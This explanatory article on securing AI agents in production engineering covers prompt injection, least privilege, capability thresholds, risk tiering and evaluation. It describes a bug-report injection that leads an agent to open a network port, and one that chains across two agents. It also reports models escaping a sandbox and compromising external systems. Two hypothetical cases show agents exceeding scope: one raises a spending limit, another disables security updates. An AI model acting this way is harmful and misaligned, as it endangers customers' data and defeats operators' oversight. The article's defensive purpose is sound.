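# Internal AI security programmes for production engineering: evaluations, red-teaming and access control

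## AI agents in production engineering and the guidance written for them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. In software engineering, agents write and revise code, change server and network settings, and start releases of new software to users. An organisation's production environment, or production, is the live code, data and infrastructure that its users depend on. A mistake there can take a service offline or expose customers' records, and some mistakes, such as deleting a database along with its backups, cannot be undone. An internal AI security programme is the set of rules, tests and technical limits an organisation uses to govern the agents that can access production.

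Much of an internal AI security programme consists of practices older than language models, such as reviewing code before release, limiting who has passwords and rehearsing for outages. These practices carry over only partly to AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that governance designed for people does not always translate to autonomous agents. An agent can act faster than staff can monitor it, and it may take different actions when given the same request twice.

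### How an agent works

The language model inside an agent takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, run a program or contact a server by itself. Separate software, which engineers call the harness or scaffolding, does those things. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) define an agent as typically consisting of at least one generative model plus scaffolding that equips it with tools.

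Suppose an engineer asks an agent to double the memory of a service that keeps crashing. The harness sends the model a block of text, called the context, containing the request, the organisation's standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The first call might search the code for the service's memory setting. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the context and sends the longer text back to the model. In its next replies, the model may call tools to open a file, then edit a single line, then run a test. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. Some systems also keep a memory between tasks, and some agents can start other agents to handle parts of a job.

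An agent acts on the outside world only through its harness, so what it can do depends on the tools the harness provides. Coding products such as Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot supply tools for editing files and usually a shell, which is a command line for running programs. If the shell is unrestricted, the agent can use almost any program on the machine.

An AI agent has whatever credentials it finds in the environment where it runs. When a tool contacts another system, that system requires proof of identity, normally a secret key or a token. It grants access according to that credential, whether a person or a model composed the request. If an engineer starts an agent on a laptop that is already logged in to the company's cloud account, the agent may be able to do anything the engineer can.

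Organisations mostly steer coding agents with configuration files in ordinary English, which the harness copies into the model's context. If a line in such a file forbids changes to the billing database and the model produces the forbidden tool call anyway, the line does not block it. Some harnesses also accept settings that software enforces. Claude Code, for instance, can restrict the list of tools when a session starts and run a check before each tool call.

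Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 6,145 agent configuration files from a sample of 10,008 public code repositories. Fewer than 1% of the files declared any limits on permissions, compared with 33% of the files that control automated build-and-release workflows on GitHub. Madatha calls this result indicative only, because the program that searched for the declarations was fragile and found just 31 true cases. The search also misses limits that a company imposes elsewhere, for example through the agent's credentials. The evidence is firmer that teams copy these files from one another. About 10% of the files were exact duplicates across independent repositories, and three quarters of the matching pairs were between different organisations. A fair number of agents with write access to code may therefore run on instructions written at another organisation.

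### From a proposed change to production

A fictional company illustrates how an agent's edit reaches a running service. The company runs an online service, rents access to a language model from the firm that trained it, and uses an agent to work on its infrastructure. The agent reads the code repository (the shared store that holds every version of the company's code), proposes changes, runs a trial of each change and can request a deployment. It handles 2,000 tasks a week, or about one every five minutes, day and night. At that rate, a fault that affects one task in a thousand occurs about twice a week.

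Like many firms, the example company describes its infrastructure in text files that specify how many servers run, which network connections they accept and which programs may read which database. Editing these files is how the infrastructure gets changed. The agent's edit begins as a proposed change, which shows the old and new lines side by side and leaves the main version of the code unchanged. The deployment pipeline, the automated steps that take a code change into production, then builds the software, runs the tests and scans for known flaws. For an infrastructure change, the pipeline also does a trial run, which compares the new description with what is actually running and lists everything the change would create, alter or delete. A reviewer reads the change and the trial run's output. After approval, the change joins the main version, and the agent may request its deployment. The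 pipeline then applies the change to production. Cautious firms apply it to a small share of the servers first.

In this arrangement, the pipeline holds the production credentials, and the agent can only request a deployment. This is much safer than giving the agent an administrator's password, but the protection is only as strong as the checks between request and deployment. If the pipeline grants every request that passes the tests, an agent with permission to make requests can deploy any change that passes them.

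The trial also needs care. To compare the description with the live systems, the pipeline has to log in to them with at least read access, and it may execute code contained in the proposed change while preparing the comparison. An agent that can only propose changes may therefore be able to run its own code on a machine that holds credentials.

### Prompt injection and least privilege

In prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. This works because the harness gives the model the engineer's request, the company's rules and the contents of a file from the internet as one stretch of text. Labels can mark each part, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority, but this is a learned tendency that a well-made injected instruction sometimes overrides. Attackers either type the instruction into the system themselves (direct injection)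 or plant it where the agent will come across it (indirect injection). ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware, and note that web search can also bring hostile text into the context.

Coding agents read a lot of text written by outsiders, including library documentation, bug reports and comments in borrowed code. Madatha cites experiments in which Liu and colleagues poisoned external repository content and recorded high attack success rates (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal) against Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

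At the example company, the attack might start with a bug report from an attacker posing as a customer. Below the bug description, the attacker adds a request for automated tools to open a network port so that the fault can be reproduced. The agent reads the report and adds the open port to its change. The tests pass and the trial runs without error, because the change is technically valid. The attacker has not stolen a password and has no account at the company. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy, in which someone with few privileges gets a trusted system to do what they could not do themselves. As the six agencies observe, it also delays detection, because the logs show a trusted agent acting under its own identity.

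Least privilege means giving a person or system only the access its task needs, for only as long as needed. It limits the harm that injections, plain errors and misuse by insiders can cause, though it does not prevent injections. The agencies give the example of an agent that installs software patches and has permission to write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The insider is outside the privileged IT group and uses no hidden text or clever technique, but the agent can delete the logs because its own permissions allow it.

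Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. A payroll program does the same few things every month, so an administrator can list what it needs. An infrastructure agent may need write access to the network settings for one task and only read access to some logs for the next. If the example company gives its agent one fixed set of permissions that covers all 2,000 weekly tasks, almost every task runs with more access than it requires. Google's *Controls*, the catalogue of safeguards in its Secure AI Framework, treats least privilege as an upper bound, within which an agent's privileges should adapt to the user's request and to trusted information about the context. The six agencies similarly recommend limiting access by resource, operation and time, and ending any extra rights as soon as the sub-task ends. Even with these limits, when a task requires the power to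 change production, that power can be abused until the task ends.

### Frontier developers and adopting organisations

A frontier developer trains the most capable models and also uses them internally. An adopting organisation uses models built by others to do its own engineering. The example company is an adopting organisation, as are most companies with agents in their pipelines.

Several duties follow from who controls what. Only the frontier developer can retrain the model, so the developer must make it more resistant to injected instructions and test it for dangerous abilities before release. The developer also decides which customers may use the most dangerous of those abilities, and must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The adopting organisation knows which of its databases hold customer records and which credentials its agents carry,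 so it is responsible for agent permissions, the rules for reviewing changes and the logs of what each agent did, even if it buys a better model.

Google divides the work in much the same way. Its framework lists who can implement each control, "Model Creators" or "Model Consumers". It assigns cleaning the training data to creators, and all the controls specific to agents (permissions, user approval of actions, logging of activity) to consumers. Both share incident response, threat detection and red-teaming, in which people or tools act as adversaries to find failures that planned tests miss. Leaving every agent-specific control to the customer suits Google, which sells models, but the division is still roughly right because the customer issues the credentials.

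A two-way split hides the vendor that sells a finished coding agent but did not train the model inside it. Many adopting organisations buy from such a vendor, whose default settings determine what the agent can do on its first day. ASD's ACSC and its partners allow for this by addressing developers, vendors and operators. Their advice on design is mainly for developers of agents, on development for developers and vendors, and on deployment and operation for vendors and operators. The example company is an operator, though the agencies suggest that operators also use the design and development advice when they choose a product.

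A frontier developer whose agents work on its own infrastructure has both sets of duties. It faces them earlier than anyone else because its staff use new models before customers do.

The division of responsibilities among AI developers, deployers and users is still partly unsettled. If the example company's agent follows an injected instruction, the company has the record of tool calls, but the developer may have records of the model's side of the exchange that the company cannot see. In May 2026, NIST gathered more than 400 participants to discuss how organisations should manage AI incidents. Its announcement of the results, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying these responsibilities as future work.

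### The guidance, its authors and its force

The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence", which US federal bodies have had to use in place of "artificial intelligence" since autumn 2026. President Trump signed the executive order requiring the change, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. Its stated reason is that the older term no longer reflects what the technology can do, according to the text printed in the Hindustan Times's *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, and that agencies need not revise older documents. A federal page about "SI agents" therefore covers the same coding assistants as last year's page about AI agents, and does not claim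 that they surpass human intelligence.

Two NIST projects have changed their names as a result. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* had "Securing AI Systems" in its title until 20 October 2026. The other project began as a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, and its page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*.

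These are among the six documents most relevant to the example company. The six also include an industry list from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, and Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Security*, a chapter of its cloud security benchmark. None of the six is law, but a statute, a regulator or a customer's contract can oblige a company to follow such guidance.

| Guidance | Audience | Status |
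|---|---|---|
| *Careful adoption*, from ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Published May 2026; voluntary |
| Control overlays, from NIST | Organisations that use or develop AI systems | In development; no overlay for agents yet |
| Cybersecurity Framework profile, from Megas and colleagues | Organisations that manage cyber risk from AI | Preliminary draft of December 2025; voluntary |
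| Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from OWASP | Builders and defenders of agent software | 2026 edition; voluntary |
| Secure AI Framework, from Google | Creators and consumers of models | Company guidance; voluntary |
| Cloud security benchmark, from Microsoft | Customers of Microsoft's cloud | Company guidance; voluntary |

The six-agency guidance is the only finished government document in the table that is about agents throughout. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. ASD's ACSC wrote it with CISA and the NSA from the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies sort the risks into five categories. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its work requires. Design and configuration risks come from choices made before any task begins, such as checking an agent's permissions only at start-up. Behaviour risks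 arise when an agent pursues a goal in ways nobody intended. For example, an agent whose goal is to maximise uptime might switch off security updates because they force reboots. Structural risks come from the links among agents, tools and outside components, through which one failure can spread. Accountability risks arise because it is hard to establish afterwards which component caused an action and who is responsible for it.

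The agencies advise organisations to manage these risks within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They argue that AI systems are IT systems, which run on ordinary hardware and software, communicate over networks and face many of the same attacks, so the established methods for managing identities, monitoring systems and responding to incidents also apply to them. The example company would therefore include its infrastructure agent in the same access reviews and incident plans as everything else it runs. The agencies also describe gaps in the security tools for agents and call the relevant standards immature, so organisations would need to extend their existing programmes, and a company with a weak programme gets little from the advice.

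Another of their recommendations is hard to reconcile with production engineering. The agencies write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and changing live infrastructure is ordinarily neither. Yet they also recommend human approval before an agent takes a high-impact action, which would be pointless if nobody gave agents such work. The example company could take the strict reading and let its agent only draft changes. Or it could argue that review, testing and staged release reduce the risk of each task to an acceptable level. The second reading suits a company that already has the agent running, so the company needs evidence for it.

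NIST's overlays should eventually be more specific. SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts it to one kind of system. NIST has proposed five overlays for AI, covering generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and the security of AI developers. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive overlay in January 2026. In early December 2026 the project listed nothing else, and both agent overlays were still proposed use cases. For now, a company that wants to govern its agents from SP 800-53 has to choose and adapt the controls itself. Microsoft's benchmark helps somewhat, because it lists the corresponding SP 800-53 controls under its recommendations.

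The Cybersecurity Framework profile works at a higher level. The framework is NIST's general set of outcomes that a security programme should reach. Megas and colleagues, from NIST and the research organisation MITRE, apply it to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* described the profile as voluntary and reported that a full initial public draft would follow later in 2026. NIST held working sessions on the text in April and May. According to a notice of the sessions from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, agentic AI was among the topics NIST was strengthening after public comments. The December 2025 text is therefore likely to change on agents, and a company that builds on it should expect some rework.

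NIST is also revising its taxonomy of attacks. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft covering attacks on AI agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). According to the OECD's summary, the 2025 edition already covered direct and indirect prompt injection. A taxonomy gives a company and its suppliers the same terms for describing what went wrong, though it imposes no controls.

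OWASP is best known for its list of the ten most serious risks in web applications, and it later produced a similar list for language models. ASD's ACSC and its partners caution that the language-model list concentrates on weaknesses of the models and may not cover attacks specific to agents. The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* covers agents, and the agencies recommend it as a resource. A company can use such a list to check whether it has overlooked a familiar kind of attack, but not to establish that a particular agent is safe.

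Microsoft's framework gives more implementation detail than Google's. Google describes each control in a sentence or short paragraph and links it to the risks it addresses, which is useful for planning a programme. Microsoft writes for its cloud customers and specifies product settings. It calls for least privilege for agent functions, continuous red-teaming and the use of approved models only, and it rates model approval "must have". The rating is not binding, but customers can set a policy in Microsoft's cloud that blocks the deployment of any model outside an approved list.

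## What makes a capability high-risk

A high-risk capability is something a model can do, or something an organisation permits an agent to do, that could cause serious or irreversible harm. Guidance often uses "capability" for both ability and permission, but the two are separate. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a web browser and write code to exploit it acquired that ability in training, and keeps it regardless of who uses the model. An agent that can delete a database can do so because someone gave it a credential, which the same person can quickly revoke.

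A test by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how much safeguards can hide a model's ability. The models it sells to everyone carry filters that block most cyber security work because, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the skills a security team uses to find and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage attack exercises, with five attempts at each exercise under each of three levels of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that with an ordinary customer's access, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The model completed 4 of the 50 with the access Anthropic gives to approved defenders, and 34 with the access for approved attack-testing teams. The first result alone would have made the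 model look harmless, so a threshold for ability has to refer to what the model can do when nothing blocks it.

### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI capabilities that could lead to "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical.

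In cybersecurity, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if, with tools and without human intervention, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Zero-day exploits are attacks on flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

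High mostly covers models that let attackers do much more of what they already do, while Critical covers models that enable attacks with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and in cybersecurity also before large-scale internal use. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. The definitions use terms such as "reasonably hardened" and "many" without attaching numbers to them, so two careful assessors could disagree about the same test results.

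OpenAI's models crossed both thresholds within a year. In December 2025 the company was planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, and later placed GPT-5.6 Sol at the same level. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for a model called Astra. On 1 September, it classified Astra as the first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026). The evidence included an expert-led test in which Astra took over a hardened browser, escaped its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to confine running code) and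 ran commands on the underlying machine.

The framework's thresholds for AI self-improvement are based on how much a model speeds up research. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by a superhuman research agent, or by a generation of model improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI considers self-improvement a danger because new abilities could appear faster than the company can test and contain them.

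Anthropic also began with fixed levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy defined capability levels with required protections for each, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put those protections in place. A substantially rewritten version followed in February 2026. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around a safety roadmap and periodic risk reports, and covers the old safety levels in an appendix. Anthropic still uses thresholds but revises them, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated ones for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Much of that report concerns the likelihood of harm. It argues, among other things, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that protections would probably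 limit the damage from a misaligned model. OpenAI's thresholds cover only the first part of that argument, which is what a model can do.

Google's equivalent is the critical capability level. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats cybersecurity as a misuse risk, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator thezvi interprets Google's assessment to mean that the company cannot rule out that the model has crossed various thresholds. This is weaker than a finding that it has, but it deserves some weight. OpenAI used the same words about Astra less than four weeks before placing it at Critical, and it tightened the model's security controls straight away.

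An adopting organisation cannot convert one company's levels into another's. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds, and that each company would have to prove it has adequate safeguards before its models cross one. OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. The OpenAI thresholds may also change, since the company promises in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework.

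The thresholds are also far too high for a company to use as its own definition of serious harm. The example company could go bankrupt from losing a few million dollars. A rating below High means only that the developer does not expect the model to help cause a national disaster. It is of very little use in deciding whether an agent built on the model should have the password to the billing database.

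### Ranking what an agent may do

For permissions, ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly. They name system resets, traffic leaving the network and the deletion of critical records as actions where an error could do enough harm to justify a human checkpoint. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies give no scale or formula for combining the three factors, so each organisation has to make its own.

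An agent's impact should be rated by the worst action its credentials allow. Impact is the easiest factor to get wrong because people tend to picture the agent's usual task. An agent that normally restarts one service, but uses an administrator's token to do it, should get the same impact rating as an administrator.

Reversibility depends on the surroundings as much as on the action. Deleting a database is reversible only if a recent copy exists that the agent cannot delete with the same credentials. Opening a network port can do permanent harm even if the company closes it within a minute, because an intruder may have taken customer records in that time. Anthropic's August risk report makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from the company's internal use of models, which is sensible for smaller organisations too.

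A rare error can cost more in total than a common one if it is severe enough. The example company's infrastructure agent handles 2,000 tasks a week, or about 104,000 a year. If it makes a wrong but harmless network setting once in 1,000 tasks, and each one costs $500 to find and correct, those errors cost about $52,000 a year. If it also deletes a customer database and its backups once in 100,000 tasks, at a cost of $5 million, the company should expect about one deletion a year, costing roughly a hundred times as much as all the wrong network settings that year.

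The figures are invented, and a real company would struggle to estimate the second probability, because it would have to run the agent for about a year to observe an error rate of one in 100,000. Attackers make the estimate even less reliable, because someone who finds an injected instruction that works can use it again the next day. A low estimate of likelihood is therefore a poor reason to move an irreversible, high-impact action into a lower tier. Likelihood is more useful for ranking ordinary, recoverable errors.

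### Permissions that are dangerous in combination

A list of high-risk actions can miss dangers that come from combining several permissions. In 2026 guidance, the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, advised that no single agent should combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. With all three, an attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content that lead the agent to send out the sensitive data. Removing any one of them blocks this route to theft.

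Meta calls its version the "Agents Rule of Two" because an agent may have two of the three properties but not all three. A company can apply the rule without knowing how well a model resists prompt injection. This is an advantage, since *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, advises that operators must assume a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it (Dehghantanha, 2026).

The SANS and AWS form of the rule is mainly about data theft. But an agent that reads hostile bug reports and can rewrite firewall settings may do great damage without sending any data out. Meta's version counts the ability to change a system's state as well as outside communication. That makes it better for production engineering, where agents are used mainly to change systems.

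### Hard cases

An agent's permissions can make it high-risk even if its model is weak. A weak model with administrator credentials would not reach any developer's threshold, because it could not find a zero-day exploit. It could still delete the database, which takes one command and no hacking skill. The six agencies describe a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a low-risk tool connected to the agent can then alter contracts and approve payments. This attack does not require a capable model, and using a better one would not remove the risk created by the agent's permissions.

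A strong model should count as high-risk even with no network access, until there is evidence that the isolation holds against that particular model. It would come out low on a ranking of permissions alone, but the isolation is enforced by software, and a model at the Critical level is good at finding flaws in software. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now judges whether protections are sufficient for a model's "capabilities and access" together. Code written by an isolated model can also reach production without an exploit if engineers copy it there.

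Read-only access is high-risk if it lets an agent see passwords or secret keys, because whoever obtains a key can do everything the key permits. A ranking based on deletions and resets would wrongly place such an agent near the bottom. Dehghantanha lists the credentials an agent holds among the assets to protect, along with sensitive data and the machines themselves. The agent may be able to leak a key even without internet access, by writing it into a proposed change that hundreds of employees and contractors can read. A scheme based on data handles this case better. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Security Program* assigns tiers by the sensitivity of the data and the consequence of the decisions, and puts any system that processes regulated data or reaches sensitive internal systems in the highest tier.

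Two agents can each pass the rule on combinations but have all three properties when they work together. Suppose one agent at the example company reads bug reports from customers and writes summaries for the staff. It has no access to sensitive data and cannot contact anyone outside the company. A second agent reads the summaries, looks up the customer's account and sends a reply by email. It handles sensitive data and communicates with the outside, but it passes the rule because the summaries count as internal text. An attacker puts an instruction in a bug report, the first agent copies it into the summary, and the second agent obeys it.

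The agencies warn that when one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the second can affect the first. SANS and AWS advise against letting any one component hold all three properties, but a company could follow that advice by splitting an agent in two and still leave the attacker's route open. It should apply the rule to every group of agents that pass text to one another, and treat a summary of untrusted text as untrusted.

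### Four agents at the example company

Suppose the company runs four agents on the same rented model and sorts them into three tiers. An agent goes in the high tier if its credentials allow serious, irreversible damage, or if it has all three dangerous properties and no person checks its actions. It goes in the medium tier if its errors could hurt customers but a reviewer or a backup would probably stop or repair them. All other agents go in the low tier.

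| Agent | What it may do | Worst plausible result | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Reads code the company has already published; drafts manual pages, which an editor publishes | A wrong instruction in the manual | Low |
| Infrastructure | Reads bug reports; proposes changes to servers and networks; requests deployment after a reviewer approves | An outage, or an open port that the reviewer missed | Medium |
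| Diagnosis | Reads production logs; searches the web for error messages | Theft of customer records or keys | High |
| Clean-up | Deletes unused storage and expired backups | Permanent loss of customer data | High |

The diagnosis agent is high-risk even though it cannot change anything. It reads logs that contain customer records, occasional passwords and untrusted text that strangers typed into the website, and its web searches can send data out in the search terms. If the company removes web search and strips the secrets from the logs, the agent drops to medium. The clean-up agent could also drop if the company replaced deletion with a 30-day hold in storage the agent cannot touch.

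The infrastructure agent's medium rating is the least certain of the four. The agent reads hostile text, has access to live settings and can cause changes, so under Meta's version of the rule it should not run unsupervised. The rating depends on the reviewer and on the isolation of the machine that holds the credentials and does the trial runs. If the pipeline approved every request that passed the tests, the agent would belong in the high tier.

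The company should also revisit the table whenever it changes the model. The credentials stay the same, but the trial machine's isolation might be enough to stop an average model and not one at the Critical level.

### Should agents do only low-risk work?

Two of these four agents are high-risk and a third is borderline, which is awkward given the six agencies' recommendation to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The agencies do not set out a formal argument for that limit, but their guidance contains the premises of one:

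1. Agents can behave unexpectedly, with or without an attacker.
2. Present evaluations cannot show that a particular agent is safe. Small changes of wording can alter the results, and the tests only partly reproduce real conditions. The agencies write that this can make reliable validation "nearly impossible".
3. Some failures will go unnoticed, given the immature tools and the speed at which agents act.
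4. An agent's privileges determine how much damage a failure can do.
5. When an organisation cannot establish how likely a failure is, it should limit the damage, even at some cost in efficiency.

For now, organisations should therefore give agents only work in which a failure would do little harm. The agencies are cautious because of the current state of the field, and they advise starting with low-risk tasks and extending access gradually.

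The usual reply is that engineering firms passed this point some time ago. Google's agents have applied memory optimisations across its data centres, freeing more than 300 tebibytes, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). They also replaced 32,000 lines of a video decoder and are rewriting more than 800,000 lines of the kernel, or core, of Google's Fuchsia operating system. SANS and AWS, whose guidance is for companies that already have agents running or in development, would let low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high, but send high-impact actions to a person regardless of confidence. Even the six agencies open their guidance by noting that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure.

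This is a weak argument about safety, because a practice can be common without being safe. Google's examples also come from a product announcement, where failure rates are unlikely to appear. The kernel code slightly supports the agencies' case, because it is still going through audits, testing and review before production.

The better objection is that the conclusion does not follow from the premises. All five premises could be true and a company could still let an agent draft changes to a sensitive system, provided that something other than the agent keeps a bad draft from doing harm. The premises rule out relying on the agent's own good behaviour. If "low-risk" describes the damage an agent could still do with every outside control in effect, the infrastructure agent may qualify, even though it works on a sensitive network. The company would have to show that its reviewers catch bad changes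 and that its isolation holds. The clean-up agent currently has nobody checking its work and no copy out of its reach, so the agencies' advice applies to it as written.

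## Evaluation before deployment

An evaluation is a planned, repeatable test that measures what a system does under stated conditions. The example company rated its infrastructure agent medium-risk because it expects a reviewer and the pipeline to stop most of the agent's bad changes. Whether stopping most of them is enough depends on how many the agent proposes, which the company will not know until it measures.

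### What to measure

An evaluation can measure at least four properties, and a system may do well on one and badly on another, so "Is the agent safe?" is too vague a question to test.

Dangerous capability is the harm a system could do if someone directed it to and nothing blocked it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured this with a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials for the network, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. AISI had not planted any weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median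 run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Task reliability is the share of ordinary jobs the agent does correctly. The example company would measure how often the agent's changes do what the engineer asked without breaking anything else.

The tendency to exceed scope is how often an agent acts outside the limits its operator set, with no attacker involved. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to double a service's memory, but the company's spending limit blocks the change. One agent might report the obstacle and stop, while another might raise the limit and finish the job. A test that checks only whether the memory doubled would score the second agent higher, even though it exceeded its scope.

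Resistance to attack is how well the agent withstands attempts to misuse it. Evaluators usually report the reverse, the attack success rate. That rate depends on the attacker as well as the agent, so it means little without a description of the attacks and the number of tries. If an instruction planted in a bug report works 1% of the time and the attacker files 100 such reports, the chance that at least one works is about 63%.

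Measuring dangerous capability is mostly a job for developers and public institutes. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. No ordinary company would do that to choose a coding assistant. The other properties depend on the customer's own tasks, tools and permissions, so the example company has to measure them itself.

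### Why the model alone is the wrong thing to test

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, notes that people commonly evaluate coding agents as models even though they deploy them as systems. Many apparent model failures originate elsewhere, such as in the software that finds relevant code or in the checks on the model's output. Improving one part of the system often fails to improve the finished work, so a company that buys a better model may see no benefit if its agent keeps receiving the wrong files.

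Security flaws can also come from the combination of parts. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two conventional software flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker because of other protections in the product. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent through text it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. Evaluators testing only the model would have missed the software flaws, and conventional security reviewers could have dismissed them.

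The surrounding system can also make a model look harmless. Anthropic's filters, for example, stopped all 50 of Claude Opus 5.5's attack attempts. The example company should test the model in a copy of the real pipeline, together with the harness, configuration files, tools and credentials it will have when deployed. It should record the version of each, because the result applies only to that combination.

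### Planning the tests

Testing starts with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm, by what route, and to which systems. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise organisations to base test scenarios on threat models and to include cases beyond the usual training conditions. The infrastructure agent's threat model would include a stranger who plants instructions in a bug report, an engineer who asks for more access than the job needs, and the agent itself bypassing an obstacle on its own initiative.

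Each threat becomes a scenario with a starting state, a set of permissions and a definition of failure. For the planted instruction, the company could take a real bug report, add a hidden request to open a network port, and count a failure whenever the agent's proposed change opens the port. The company should also run the original report without the hidden text, because an agent that refuses every bug report would pass the attack test but be useless. The agencies recommend varying the agent's tools, its autonomy, the presence of other agents and the timing of the test.

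Tests for dangerous capabilities should draw out everything the model can do. The agencies' suggestions include giving the model more computing time and taking the best of several answers to the same prompt. AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing changes both the measured capability of models and the apparent speed of progress. A low score from a short test that uses little computing can therefore mislead, because the model might have scored higher if the test had continued.

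To measure task reliability, the company should use ordinary settings and count every attempt. Jarmak points out that the same repeated trials can be used to answer different operational questions, and that evaluators should choose the measure whose failures resemble those in deployment. An agent that gets a job right 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries, which is what matters to an attacker who needs one working exploit. It has only a 43% chance of succeeding all eight times, which is closer to what matters to an engineer who deploys every change.

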